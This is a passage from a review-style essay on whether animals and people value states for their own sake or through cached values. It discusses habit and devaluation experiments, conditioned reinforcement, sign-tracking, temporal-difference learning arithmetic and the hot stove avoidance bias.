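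Some behavior in the replications did look like habit. Pool's and Gera's teams sorted participants by how much they had changed their pressing after devaluation, and most people in both training groups had hardly changed it. The researchers concluded that one day of training on the task is enough to create habits, so two more days add nothing.

Vázquez-Millán and colleagues think these people still wanted the snack, since they didn't have to eat it while they were full and could take it home. Some may have believed that earning more snacks meant doing better in the experiment, or pressed because they were bored. If someone presses for a chocolate to eat tomorrow, the experimenter has failed to make the chocolate worthless, and the person is pursuing a goal in the ordinary sense.

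To test this, they replaced the snacks with money and told participants after training that one of the two outcomes now meant a loss. They analyzed 107 students, 55 of whom had trained for one day and 52 for three. Both groups pressed much less for the losing outcome. When the researchers sorted people as Pool and Gera had, the more sensitive cluster included 31 of the 55 with one day of training and 40 of the 52 with three. If anything, the extra training went with better adjustment. Many people in the less sensitive cluster had also cut back, and a few had never pressed for the losing outcome during the test. The sorting method misplaced them because they had pressed so rarely to begin with.

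People who rated the devalued outcome as more pleasant also changed their behaviour less, and Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found a similar relationship when they reanalysed the data of Pool and Gera. The correlations were modest, at 0.32 in the new experiment and about 0.20 and 0.28 in the older data, so even the largest would account for only about a tenth of the differences between people. The true relationship may be stronger, because pleasantness ratings are a rough measure of what someone wants, but these correlations do not show that weak devaluation explains every case. The experiment also changed both the kind of reward and the method of devaluation, and had no group that used the original snacks. Telling people that a key now loses money may prompt them to think in a way that feeling full does not.

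Experiments on cues show a similar pattern. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* (Eder and Dignath, 2019) reviews studies in which a cue associated with a reward makes people work harder for that reward. Cues kept this effect after weak devaluation, such as eating to fullness, but largely lost it when the reward became completely worthless. One experiment devalued lemonade by making it taste bad. The cue for the lemonade lost its effect when participants had to drink it straight after the test, but not when they could put off drinking it.

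*Motivational control of habits* (Eder, Mitschke and colleagues, 2025) reports a brain-imaging study of this effect, with its plan and predictions registered in advance. Forty-one participants played stockbrokers. They learned which shape went with which of three invented currencies and, separately, which button earned each currency. Seeing a currency's shape then made them press its button more. When the researchers announced that one currency was worth nothing, participants pressed its button almost 90 per cent less when shown a neutral shape, and the currency's own shape no longer reliably increased pressing. The shapes for the other two currencies still increased pressing for them.

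Eder and colleagues expected the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex to be involved in the effort of holding back a habit. If people had been making that effort, the region should have become more active when they saw the devalued currency's shape, but its activity fell relative to the neutral shape. This result is hard to interpret because the response to the neutral shape changed most between the two tests, and the researchers had no firm explanation for that. The change in behaviour is clearer, but it doesn't show what happens after overtraining, since the participants had not practised the buttons for long and had never used them in response to the shapes before the first test.

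### Evidence that some people do form habits

Evidence for habits in people also comes from outside the snack experiments. The preprint *Distributed activity in the human posterior putamen distinguishes goal-directed from habitual control* (Johri, Kluen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 199 healthy volunteers and psychiatric patients who swiped in one direction for gold coins and in the other for silver ones. After one kind of coin lost its value, many participants swiped only for the other kind, while many others divided their swipes about equally between the two. Of the 108 volunteers in the first group analysed, 55 counted as goal-directed and 53 as habitual.

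To check that the devaluation had worked, Johri and colleagues let participants choose freely between the two coins before the swiping test, and excluded the small number who did not clearly prefer the valuable one. The people they classed as habitual therefore seem to have understood which coin was worth having. Activity during training in the left posterior putamen, the human counterpart of the dorsolateral striatum, also predicted which class a person would fall into. The predictions were right about 63 per cent of the time in the first group, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing, and were also better than chance in separate groups of volunteers and patients.

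But the people classed as goal-directed also knew more accurately which swipe earned which coin. Someone who isn't sure of this can want the gold coin and still swipe the wrong way. How well people knew which swipe went with which cue did not predict habitual behaviour, though people acting from habit would be expected to know this well. Poor learning could therefore explain some of these results, while weak devaluation is unlikely to explain them.

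Experiments with a time limit give stronger evidence that practice matters. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues describe a task by Robert Hardwick and colleagues in which people learned the right response to each of four stimuli, either in one session or over four days. The experimenters then changed the right response for two of the stimuli. When people had to answer very quickly, those with four days of practice made more of the old responses than those with one session, but the difference disappeared when they had a little more time.

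Hardwick's task changed which response was correct, so it is not a standard devaluation test, but it could explain why the experiments with snacks failed to show habits. Those participants could respond at their own pace, which would have hidden a habit that controls only the first fraction of a second. On present evidence, a trained response in people can meet the first mark under time pressure, but it usually stops doing so when the person has time to think and the reward has really lost its value.

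### Habits that store no values

If an animal or person keeps responding after a successful devaluation, something has preserved the response without tracking the reward's current worth. It could be a cached value, or a habit of the kind Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig propose, which grows stronger simply because the animal repeats an action in the same situation. On their account, reward matters only because it gives the animal a reason to perform the action in the first place.

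A simple version of this account needs one number for each action in each situation, which can be called H(s,a), the strength of the habit. Each time the agent performs the action, the strength rises:

H(s,a) ← H(s,a) + α[1 − H(s,a)]

The strengths of the actions the agent did not perform fall towards zero in the same way. The update looks like the one for cached values, but it has no reward term. The quantity in brackets measures how surprising the action was, given what the agent usually does in that situation.

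Suppose two rats each press a lever 50 times, and each press immediately earns a pellet. The first rat's pellets are worth 1 and the second's are worth 0.2. With a learning rate of 0.1, the cached value of pressing ends up close to 1 in the first rat and close to 0.2 in the second, but habit strength ends up close to 1 in both. If the pellets then stop and the first rat presses another 10 times, its cached value falls to about 0.35, while its habit strength rises slightly.

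Neither number changes when an experimenter spoils the pellets away from the lever. The devaluation test therefore cannot distinguish the two accounts, and other manipulations have to do it:

| What the experimenter does | If a cached value drives the action | If repetition drives the action |
|---|---|---|
| Spoils the reward, then tests without it | The action continues | The action continues |
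| Lets the action be repeated without reward | The action weakens | The action strengthens |
| Gives a larger reward for the same number of repetitions | The action is stronger | The action is equally strong |
| Offers a new action that leads to the same state | The state's value can help train it | Earlier repetition gives no help |

*Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, the 2024 study that objected to treating habits as model-free learning, varied how often people made a response separately from how much it was worth. People who had made a choice more often during training showed a stronger habit for it at test. This habit was largely unrelated to other researchers' value-based measures of habit. Repetition can therefore produce something like a habit in people, although the result does not rule out a value-based process as well.

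### Learning from mistakes, or repeating them

Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, comes closer to directly testing what happens when an unrewarded action is repeated. She analysed seven datasets with a total of 594 participants. In the main task, people saw pictures one at a time and learned by trial and error which of three responses was correct for each. They learned the responses for two to six pictures at once. People can remember the last result for each of two or three pictures, but this becomes difficult with six, so they rely more on a slower kind of learning.

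Collins looked at which wrong response people chose when they made a mistake. Each picture had two wrong responses. A value learner that had tried one of them several times would avoid it, because each failure lowers that response's cached value. People did avoid their earlier mistakes when there were few pictures. With six pictures, their past mistakes seemed to make no difference in four of the five datasets that included sets of that size. In two datasets, the mistakes people made late in learning were ones they had made more often than the other wrong response.

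Models that combined short-term memory with value learning could not reproduce this, even when failures had no effect on the learned values. In the best-fitting model, the slow process strengthened the person's response equally whether the feedback was "correct" or "incorrect". The same kind of model also best fitted data from 34 people who had done a version of the task with unreliable feedback.

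On its own, a process that strengthens mistakes as readily as successes performed at chance in simulations. It became useful when Collins combined it with a memory process that does respond to reward. Memory steers the agent towards the better option, so the agent chooses that option more often, and repetition strengthens the choice. The combined process makes choices much like those of a value learner. Researchers who fit a value-learning model to these choices could easily report cached values that the agent does not have.

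The result is strong evidence against one common explanation of how people learn in this kind of task. It is less clear how far it applies to long-practised actions. Collins counts learning as late from the sixth encounter with a picture onwards, whereas Adams's heavily trained rats had made 500 rewarded presses. Her task also relies on right-or-wrong feedback, which people might process differently from food.

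### A dopamine signal for repeated actions

If repetition strengthens habits, the brain needs some signal of what the animal has just done and how expected it was. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, looked for one in mice. The mice heard a burst of tones and went to the left or right port for a reward, depending on whether the tones were mostly low or high. The researchers measured dopamine in the ventral striatum and in the tail of the striatum, at the back.

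In the ventral striatum, dopamine followed the usual TD error. It rose with reward and dipped without it, and over training it began responding to the sounds that predicted reward. In the tail of the striatum, dopamine rose when the mouse moved towards the side opposite the recording site, and it barely responded to reward. This movement signal shrank as the mice learned which way to go for each sound. When the researchers replaced a familiar sound with white noise, the signal grew again, although the movement was the same. Rewards larger or smaller than the mouse expected did not significantly change it. These results are consistent with the movement signal measuring how unexpected an action was in its situation.

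Greenstreet and colleagues then stimulated dopamine release in the tail of the striatum as the mice made a choice. The mice became more likely to make that choice again after the same sound. Stimulation at the time of the outcome had no such effect. The signal can therefore reinforce a choice as well as accompany movement.

In the same study's model, an animal cannot learn to find reward from the movement signal alone, because the signal would strengthen whatever the animal happened to do first. The animal also needs the TD error to learn the right action. The mouse brain therefore seems to learn from repetition in addition to learning from value.

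The habits that survive devaluation in rats and mice depend on the dorsolateral striatum, which lies in front of the tail. Greenstreet and colleagues recorded from the rear part of that region and found that dopamine there did respond to reward. It is therefore risky to apply the finding about the tail to lever-pressing habits, though this does not show that those habits rest on cached values.

### How value-based accounts can reply

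The rat results are some evidence against the repetition account. Rats trained extensively on two actions for two foods had repeated both actions many times, yet both stayed sensitive to devaluation, which repetition alone does not predict. A defender could reasonably answer that a rat that sometimes presses and sometimes pulls does not form a strong link between the chamber and either action. But then habit strength depends on how consistently the rat does the same thing in the same place, not just on how often it does it.

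Value-based accounts can also explain why practice reduces sensitivity to devaluation. Okitsu and Sakai (2026), in *A single reinforcement learning model to unify habit formation and Pavlovian-instrumental interaction*, built a simulated agent that plans a few steps ahead and then uses a cached value to estimate everything that lies beyond. With a planning depth of D steps, it scores an action by adding

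r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᴰr_D + γᴰ⁺¹V(s_D₊₁)

The agent recalculates the rewards r₀ to r_D from its model of the world each time it chooses an action. The last term is the cached value of the state it expects to reach after the planned steps. If an outcome loses its worth, the planned rewards change immediately, but the cached term stays the same.

Okitsu and Sakai trained the agent to press a lever for between 1 and 40 sessions and then changed the worth of the food from 1 to −1. The more sessions the agent had completed, the less the change reduced its pressing. They attribute this to the different speeds of two kinds of learning. The agent soon learns what follows each action, so planning controls its early choices. Values for the distant future take many more sessions to build up, and they gradually contribute more to the score. The agent does not need a separate process for habits or a rule that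 switches control from planning to habit.

The same agent also pressed more for a food when it received a cue for that food, as animals and people do. This happened only when it planned at least two steps ahead, far enough to reach the food. How often an animal has repeated an action does not, alone, obviously explain this effect, because the agent learned about the cue and the lever in separate sessions.

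This shows that a value-based model can produce the pattern of habit formation. However, the evidence is a simulation with ten runs per condition, and Okitsu and Sakai did not fit the model to individual animals' choices. The model also does not account for the mistakes that Collins found, because its TD rule lowers a value when reward fails to arrive.

According to *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle*, theorists have used repetition to explain perseveration, the tendency to repeat a choice across trials, as well as the classic tests of habit. The evidence probably best supports the view that animals and people learn both from repetition and by caching values, in proportions that depend on the task. For people learning arbitrary responses to pictures, Collins gives good reason to think that repetition produces most of the effects that researchers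 had credited to cached values. Whether this also holds for rats pressing a lever is an open question. An experiment could help answer it by giving two groups of rats the same number of presses for foods of very different worth, and then devaluing the food. If the remaining pressing is equally strong in both groups, it probably comes from repetition.

Experiments have not yet settled whether valued states attract an animal. If it keeps performing an action after the reward has been devalued, that does not show such an attraction. Devaluation tests usually measure only the action the animal has already learned, so they cannot show whether it would learn a new action to reach a valued state.

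## Working for a cue that only predicts reward

If an animal wants to reach a valued state, it should be willing to learn a new way to get there. Psychologists test this with a procedure called conditioned reinforcement. *On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2025) describes the standard version. An experimenter repeatedly shows a rat a cue that means nothing to it, such as a light, and then gives it food, whatever the rat does. The experimenter then gives the rat a lever that turns on the light but delivers no food. Rats still press the lever repeatedly, and a cue that has this effect is called a conditioned reinforcer.

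Rats might press a lever because they like lights, or because there is little else to do in the chamber. Experimenters can check this by adding a second lever that produces a cue never paired with food. If the rats press more for the food cue, its history with food must be the reason. Habits that grow by repetition can't explain the preference, because rats start the test without having pressed one lever more than the other.

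A temporal-difference learner would acquire the new action without getting any food for it. Suppose the light used to come one step before food worth 1, so that with γ at 0.9 its cached value is 0.9. When the rat first presses the lever, it gets no reward but sees the light, and the error is

δ = 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 − 0 = 0.81

This positive error strengthens pressing. The food does not appear in the calculation, so the error would still be 0.81 if the food had since gone bad. But the light then goes off without any food, and the resulting error of −0.9 lowers the light's value. With a learning rate of 0.1 throughout, the value of pressing rises to about 0.31 after ten presses and falls to about 0.02 after fifty, by which time the light has lost nearly all its value.

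### Spoiling the food before the test

The rat may press because it expects the light to bring food. If so, the light is only a means to food, and the rat should lose interest in it once the food is worthless. Parkinson, Roberts and colleagues (2005) tested this in *Acquisition of instrumental conditioned reinforcement is resistant to the devaluation*. As Rigoli describes the experiment, they presented a cue followed by sugar water, and then gave the rats the sugar together with lithium chloride, the drug that Adams used to make his rats ill. After that, they introduced a lever that produced the cue, and the rats still learned to press it.

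This result is more informative about cues than Adams's. His rats had practised pressing while the food was still good, so a link between the lever and the movement could have been enough to keep them pressing. Parkinson's rats learned to press after the sugar had been devalued, so the cue must have made them learn it. The cue therefore showed the first two of the four marks together, because it still motivated the rats after devaluation and supported a new action.

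The argument depends on the rats having learned that they no longer liked the sugar. In Balleine and Dickinson's experiments, rats sometimes had to taste the food again to learn this. The amount of training may also matter, as it can for lever pressing, but Rigoli points out that nobody has examined this for conditioned reinforcement.

A rat can also work for a cue because of the particular food it signals. A restaurant sign might draw people in by reminding them of a certain meal, or by making them feel hungry or cheerful without any meal in mind. In 2008, K. A. Burke and colleagues separated these two effects in rats by training some cues to bring a specific food to mind and others to carry only the general value that different foods share. The rats pressed levers for both kinds of cue. Damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, disrupted their work for cues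 that signalled a specific food but not for cues with general value.

One would expect a cached value to provide general value. The results from brain-damaged rats also show that an intact rat may press for both reasons at once. To tell how much of a rat's work for a cue is explained by a cached value, an experimenter therefore has to devalue the food or use special training like Burke's.

### Cues that predict other cues

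Sharpe, Batchelor and Schoenbaum (2017), in *Preconditioned cues have no value*, asked whether rats would work for a cue they could link to food only by inference. They used 37 rats in two experiments. In the first, the rats heard one sound (here called the noise) followed by another (the tone) 12 times, without food. The actual sounds varied between rats. Over the next four days, the rats heard the tone 48 times, each time followed by two sucrose pellets. The noise had never come with food, but a rat that remembered both pairings could infer that the noise leads to the tone and the tone leads to pellets. Psychologists call this arrangement sensory preconditioning.

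The researchers then replaced the food magazine with two levers. One produced two seconds of the noise, and the other produced a control sound unconnected with food. The rats rarely pressed either lever and showed no preference. In a second session, the levers produced the tone and another control sound, and the same rats clearly preferred the tone. When the researchers returned the magazine, the rats spent more time in it during the noise than during the control sound, so they had evidently connected the noise with food even though they hadn't been willing to work for it.

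The second experiment used second-order conditioning, which reverses the order of training. Rats first learned that the tone came before pellets, then heard the noise followed by the tone, again 12 times and without food. Rats now pressed for the noise about as much as for the tone.

The TD error explains why the order matters. A cue gains value from the cue that follows it only if that second cue already has value. In the first experiment the tone was worth 0 when it followed the noise, so the error was 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 and the noise gained nothing. In the second experiment the tone might have been worth 0.9, which would give an error of 0.81 on the first pairing. The rats heard the same sounds equally often in both experiments and could have inferred the same thing from them. The effect of order is therefore good evidence that rats press for a cue in this task because of a value stored when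 the sounds were paired.

Sharpe and colleagues did not devalue the pellets, however, so their claim that cached value is enough relies on the work of Parkinson, Burke and others. In their own earlier recordings, dopamine neurons responded to cues that, like the noise in the first experiment, apparently have no cached value. If so, these neurons cannot be signalling only errors in cached value, and the resemblance between their activity and the TD error is somewhat weaker evidence for caching than it first appears.

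Second-order cues also often resist devaluation better than the cues they predict. In an experiment by Robert Rescorla that Rigoli describes, animals learned that a visual cue came before food and then that a tone came before the visual cue. After Rescorla devalued the food, the animals stopped responding to the visual cue but kept responding to the tone. *Understanding Associative Learning Through Higher-Order Conditioning* (Gostolupce, Lay and colleagues, 2022) reviews other experiments with the same pattern. In sensory preconditioning, by contrast, devaluing the food also reduces the response to the more remote cue.

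The likely reason is that the food was present when the animal learned about the visual cue but absent when the tone was introduced. With the visual cue, the animal could store both a value and a memory of the food. The tone could acquire the visual cue's value, or the feeling it aroused, but had little chance to become linked to the food. Without that link, spoiling the food would not weaken the response to the tone. In sensory preconditioning, the animal responds to the remote cue only because it remembers the food, so the response disappears when the food is spoiled.

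The results are similar if the experimenter leaves the food unchanged but repeatedly shows the nearer cue without it. Gostolupce and colleagues report that this reduces responding to the remote cue in sensory preconditioning but usually not in second-order conditioning. But the remote cue can lose its effect along with the nearer one if both appear at the same time, or if both are lights or both are sounds. Too many pairings can also turn a second-order cue into a signal that no food is coming, as in one study where rats received 100 pairings.

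Rescorla's animals stopped responding to the cue nearest the food, while Parkinson's rats learned to press a lever for such a cue. These results don't conflict, because the experiments measured different things. Rescorla measured responses to the cue, which are mostly preparation for the food and make little sense once the animal dislikes it. Parkinson measured lever presses whose outcome was the cue itself. Rigoli concludes that such a cue is wanted partly as a means to food and partly for itself, and that a second-order cue is wanted only for itself. The claim about second-order cues goes beyond the evidence because, as he notes, nobody has tested whether animals will learn a new action for a second-order cue after the food has lost its value.

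### Rats that are drawn to the cue itself

Some rats approach a food cue even though they gain nothing by it. In the usual test, a metal lever slides into the chamber for ten seconds and withdraws, and pellets then drop into a cup whether or not the rat touched the lever. Sign-trackers go to the lever and handle it, while goal-trackers go to the cup and wait. *Effects of Limited and Extended Pavlovian Training on Devaluation Sensitivity* (Keefer, Bacharach and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier studies which found that sign-trackers are also more willing to work for the lever cue, and that they will cross an electrified barrier to get drugs.

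*Sign Tracking, but Not Goal Tracking, is Resistant to Outcome Devaluation* (2015) states its main finding in its title. In *Individual variability in behavioral flexibility predicts sign-tracking tendency* (2015), Nasser, Chen and colleagues taught 60 rats that a light came before food pellets, then gave half of them an aversion to the pellets. They measured how long each rat spent in the food cup when the light came on, and only afterwards used a lever test to identify the sign-trackers. The sign-trackers had not reduced their time in the cup after the devaluation. Since this response was to visit the cup, an attraction to levers alone can't explain their inflexibility.

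When Nasser and colleagues gave another 24 rats second-order conditioning, the rats learned about the remote cue whether or not they were sign-trackers. This suggests, though it doesn't prove, that sign-trackers differ from other rats less in how much value they store in cues than in how well they use new information about the food.

Keefer and colleagues found that the kind of devaluation matters. They let 48 rats eat their fill of either the training pellets or ordinary chow and then tested them with the lever, once after about five training sessions and again after about 17. The goal-trackers responded less in both tests when they were full of the pellets, but the sign-trackers did so only in the second. More training therefore made the sign-trackers more sensitive to devaluation, the reverse of what happened to Adams's rats. In a separate group of 38 rats, sign-trackers with 17 sessions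 of training did not respond less after the researchers paired the pellets with illness.

Keefer and colleagues attribute the difference to what the rat has to work out. A rat that has just eaten its fill of pellets already finds them unappealing, whereas a rat that got ill in its home cage days earlier has to connect that illness with the lever in front of it. This explanation seems plausible, but other laboratories have found sign-trackers that were sensitive to illness too, so sign-tracking doesn't guarantee resistance to devaluation.

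Sign-tracking is weaker evidence of wanting than pressing a lever for a cue. Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, class it as a Pavlovian response, which a cue triggers regardless of what the response achieves. They think an animal would probably keep responding this way even if doing so made the reward less likely. A rat that nibbles a lever is using a ready-made response to signs of food and has not had to learn how to get to the lever.

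### Whether the reward function changes

Rigoli makes the strongest claim about conditioned reinforcement, which is that it shows a means becoming an end. In his framework, an outcome is an end if the reward function assigns it a nonzero number, and at most a means if the number is zero. He proposes that a cue first acquires a cached value through model-free learning. When the animal later decides what to do, that value enters its reward function, and the animal treats the cue as worth having.

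Rigoli argues that if a reward function can be learned at all, we have to allow that cached values may become part of it. He considers it too strict to rule this out by definition on the grounds that cached values only forecast reward. His argument is reasonable, but it shows only that his account could be true.

The same experiments have a simpler explanation. In the example at the start of this section, the light's cached value produced a positive TD error, which strengthened the press without changing the reward function. An actor-critic agent would learn to press this way whether or not the food had been spoiled, and without representing the light as an outcome to aim for. Both accounts predict Parkinson's result, so it can't prove Rigoli's.

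Some evidence supports his account. Rats usually perform a newly learned action in a goal-directed way, as Adams's lightly trained rats did, and Parkinson's rats had only just learned to press for the cue. If their pressing was goal-directed, the cue is the most likely goal, because the lever produced nothing else and the sugar had become unpleasant. Rigoli also suggests that such a mechanism might have evolved because it saves effort. Planning all the way to the final reward is often too complicated, as it is in chess, so an animal could aim instead at something that usually leads there. But ordinary caching already saves that effort, so this argument doesn't favour either account.

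The simplest version of Rigoli's claim, in which a cue gets a permanent place in the reward function, is hard to maintain. If the light gave a reward of 0.9 every time it came on, the value of pressing would rise to about 0.9 after fifty presses instead of falling to 0.02. Rigoli reports that conditioned reinforcers gradually stop working when animals repeatedly encounter them without the original reward (see the next section). The cue's reward would therefore have to fall along with its cached value, and counting presses would no longer distinguish the two accounts.

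A better experiment would teach the rat what the lever does before the light has any value. At first, pressing the lever only turns on the light. The experimenter then removes the lever, pairs the light with food, and later pairs the food with illness. Finally, the experimenter returns the lever but disconnects it, so pressing produces neither light nor food. If the light's value has entered a reward function that the rat uses for planning, the rat should press more from the start than a rat whose lever used to turn on a different light, because it can work out that pressing should bring the valued light. If the value works only through TD errors, the two rats should press equally little, because pressing brought the light only while the light was worth 0, and the light never appears in the final test to produce an error.

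The sensory preconditioning experiment by Sharpe and colleagues comes fairly close to testing whether rats plan for a valued cue as an end. Their rats knew that the noise led to the tone, and the tone had a value that rats would work for. A rat that planned for the tone as an end should have pressed for the noise, but so should a rat that planned for the pellets, which were still good. The rats did not press for the noise, which suggests that they weren't planning more than a step ahead at the levers, if they were planning at all. This fits the simpler reading of their behavior in this task, but it doesn't rule out that rats plan for valued cues in other tasks.

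Even if rats did press the disconnected lever, they might be planning like Okitsu and Sakai's agent, which adds a cached value at the end of its plans. Such an agent could plan to reach the light because of that value, with no change to its reward function. If it looked one step further, to the spoiled food, it would replace the light's cached value with what it knows about the food, and would lose interest in the light. An agent with the light in its reward function, looking equally far ahead, would count the light and the food separately, and might still value the light.

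Rigoli extends his conclusion to people and offers money as an example, but the devaluation experiments he cites for conditioned reinforcement used rats. In one study he reviews, children saw a visual cue followed by a reward, or watched other children get both. Both groups later worked for the cue alone more than children who had seen neither. The experimenters did not then devalue the reward, so the children may well have worked for the cue because they hoped the reward would follow. Rigoli calls the further step from concrete cues to abstract ends, such as respect for tradition, speculative.

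### Cues that become attractive at once

In all the experiments above, a cue attracted the animal because of rewards it had enjoyed in the past. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, gave rats a cue that had only been paired with something unpleasant. A metal lever slid into the chamber and a sound played just before a tube squirted salt water into the rat's mouth. The water was about three times as salty as the sea, and rats find it disgusting. A lever on the opposite wall was followed by a sugar solution, and a third lever was followed by nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the rats nibbled the sugar lever and turned away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the far wall.

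One night, the researchers injected the rats with drugs that mimic the body's signals of salt deficiency, a condition the rats had never experienced. The next day they presented the levers without delivering any solutions. The rats went to the salt lever the first time it appeared, and sniffed, grasped and nibbled it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their behaviour towards the other two levers did not change, so the drugs had not just made them more active or more attracted to levers in general.

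A cached value can't do this, because the salt lever's stored value came entirely from bad experiences, and the rats had no good experience of salt from which to correct it. Adding the body's condition to the state would not help either, because the rats had never been short of salt before.

Dayan and Berridge argue that the rats must have used a model, because they had to remember which taste the lever signalled. They also think standard models have trouble explaining the result, because a planner looks up what each outcome is worth, and these rats remembered strong salt only as nasty. Something in the rat had to give saltiness a positive value before the rat had ever enjoyed it. When the researchers gave the rats the salt water again later that day, the rats showed signs of liking it, but the lever became no more attractive than it already was.

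The lever's attraction also depended on the rats' need for salt. After five days of free access to salt, the rats were much less attracted to the salt lever when Robinson and Berridge showed it to them again, even though they had not tasted the very strong solution in the meantime. In this experiment the cue behaved like a means to salt, which is the opposite of what the first mark requires.

This does not overturn Parkinson's result, since an animal can have both a cached value for a cue and a memory of what the cue predicts. Dayan and Berridge expect the two to conflict at times. The salt experiment also measured approach to a lever, whereas Parkinson's rats had to learn an action, and a change in bodily need may take longer to affect actions. Rigoli describes a 1992 experiment by Balleine in which rats learned to press a lever for a food they had only ever eaten while hungry. Rats that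 were no longer hungry kept pressing as much as the hungry ones, and stopped only after getting the food a few times while full.

The kind of devaluation may matter too. Parkinson's team devalued the sugar with illness. After long training, Keefer's sign-trackers did respond to being full, but still not to illness. Parkinson's result therefore doesn't show whether a rat that has just drunk its fill of sugar would still learn to press for the sugar cue.

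## How outdated values are corrected, and when they are not

Devaluation tests give the animal little chance to learn at the lever, whereas the fourth mark requires repeated visits without reward. A cached value should fade over those visits at a rate set by the TD update.

### How fast a cached value fades

Suppose a state used to lead directly to a reward and has a cached value of V₀, but the episode now ends there with nothing. If the current value is V, each visit produces an error of 0 + 0 − V = −V. The learner therefore takes away a fraction α of the value and keeps the rest. After n unrewarded visits the value is

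V₀(1 − α)ⁿ

With α at 0.1, the value halves in about seven visits (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48). A tenth of the original remains after 22 visits, and less than a ten-thousandth after 100. With α at 0.01, halving takes 69 visits. The value never reaches exactly zero, but it soon becomes too small to outweigh any worthwhile alternative. If the reward function gave the state a reward of 1, the error would be 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 on every visit, and the value would stay at 1.

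When a reward is removed, the values of earlier states start to fall later. Suppose state A leads to state B, and B leads to the end of the episode, where the reward used to be. For simplicity, γ is 1, the learning rate is 0.1, and both values start at 1. On the first unrewarded trip, the agent leaves A before the reward fails to arrive, so the error at A is 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 and only B's value falls, to 0.9. On the second trip, A's value moves a tenth of the way towards 0.9, to 0.99.

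The general formula has two parts. After n trips, (1 − α)ⁿ of A's own starting value is left. Each trip has also added something from B. On trip k, B is worth (1 − α)ᵏ⁻¹ when the agent leaves A, and the learner adds α times that to A. The remaining n − k trips then shrink this contribution by (1 − α)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, which leaves α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹ whichever trip it came from. There are n such contributions, so A's value is

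(1 − α)ⁿ + nα(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹

After seven trips this is about 0.85, against 0.48 for B. The table adds a third state that leads to A.

| Unrewarded trips | Next to the reward (B) | One step earlier (A) | Two steps earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| 17 | 0.17 | 0.48 | 0.76 |
| 27 | 0.06 | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 50 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.11 |

For each step back from the end of a route, a value takes about ten more trips to halve. An agent can therefore still set out readily after the last stage has lost almost all its value. Someone who watched only the start might think the agent wanted to be there for its own sake, and would have to wait much longer than someone watching the end to find out otherwise.

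The lag is worse if the agent visits only the later state. If B's value falls to zero while the agent stays away from A, A's value remains 1, because the learner updates a state only on leaving it. This may be why second-order cues usually keep their effect after the nearer cue has lost its own. Rigoli describes a case in which the cues predicted shock, and takes it as evidence that animals avoid such cues for their own sake. But a cached value would give the same result, because the rats had not encountered the remote cue since the nearer one became harmless, so they had no prediction error to learn from.

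### When learning slows down or stops

The formula assumes a constant learning rate. Some learners average all their experience, so their learning rate falls with each visit. After N visits with a reward of 1 and n visits with no reward, the average is N/(N + n). A learner with the 500 rewarded presses of Adams's heavily trained rats would need 500 unrewarded presses to halve its value, while one with 100 rewarded presses would need 100. Seven unrewarded presses would lower the first learner's value only from 1 to about 0.99. Such a value might look permanent in a short experiment, but it is still a forecast, and a sensible one if the world rarely changes.

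If learning is off altogether, α is 0 and the formula gives V₀ for every n. The state then keeps its pull through any number of disappointments. But every other number in the agent is equally fixed, including ones that were wrong from the start, so persistence in such an agent is no evidence that it treats the state as an end. It does mean that an observer can't tell the two apart by waiting. (A later section considers trained artificial agents in this condition.)

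### The avoidance trap

Even with an adequate learning rate, a learner needs to visit a state to correct that state's value, and it chooses where to go partly by its current values. Learners repeat what has gone well, so they are biased against options that at first look worse than they are. Denrell and March (2001) called this bias the hot stove effect in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*.

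Suppose one action gives a reward of 0 or 2 with equal probability, an average of 1, and another always gives 0.8. The cached values start out correct, and the agent always takes the action with the higher value. With α at 0.5, a single reward of 0 lowers the risky action's value from 1 to 0.5. The agent then switches to the safe action and never tries the risky one again, so the low value is never corrected. If the first reward is 2, the value rises to 1.5, which is too high, but the agent keeps taking the risky action, and later rewards will correct the overestimate.

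With α at 0.1, the same agent needs three rewards of 0 at the outset before it gives up, though a bad enough run will eventually occur. Denrell and March likewise found that slower or less precise learning weakens the bias. However, a slower learner also takes longer to give up on bad options.

An agent's estimate can be biased even if it doesn't avoid the option completely. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, gives the example of a learner that samples an option twice, then ten more times if the average so far is positive but only once more if it is negative. The payoffs have a true average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, yet the learner's expected final average is −0.14, and about 59 per cent of such learners end up with a negative average. This happens because the extra samples bring a high first average much closer to 0 than a low one. A first average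 of +1 is expected to shrink to about 0.17, but one of −1 only to about −0.67. Denrell proves that the bias also affects a learner that moves its estimate a fixed fraction of the way towards each new payoff, which is how cached values are updated. If the learner averages its payoffs instead, the bias disappears in the long run as long as it keeps sampling.

Researchers disagree about how much of human behaviour the hot stove effect explains. Denrell considers the experimental support good, whereas Fujikawa, in *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*, says earlier research on choices from experience reached mixed conclusions. One proposed example is distrust. People who wrongly believe that others can't be trusted avoid dealing with them, and so don't learn that they were wrong. According to *Hot Stove Effect*, a summary of this research, other people often end this avoidance,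 for example when a friend or employer gets someone to do something they would have avoided.

In rodents, avoidance can last long after the danger has gone and still eventually fade. *Computation in Psychotherapy, or How Computational Psychiatry Can Aid Learning-Based Psychological Therapies* describes an experiment in which a light came on about ten seconds before a shock. The experimenters then let the animals jump over a barrier to safety and, at the same moment, switched the shocks off. Over the next 20 trials the animals jumped sooner and sooner. They kept jumping for many trials, but after 270 they were staying past the point when the shock used to come. This probably happened because they could not avoid the light itself, so each harmless trial gave them another chance to revise what it predicted, and because jumping took some effort.

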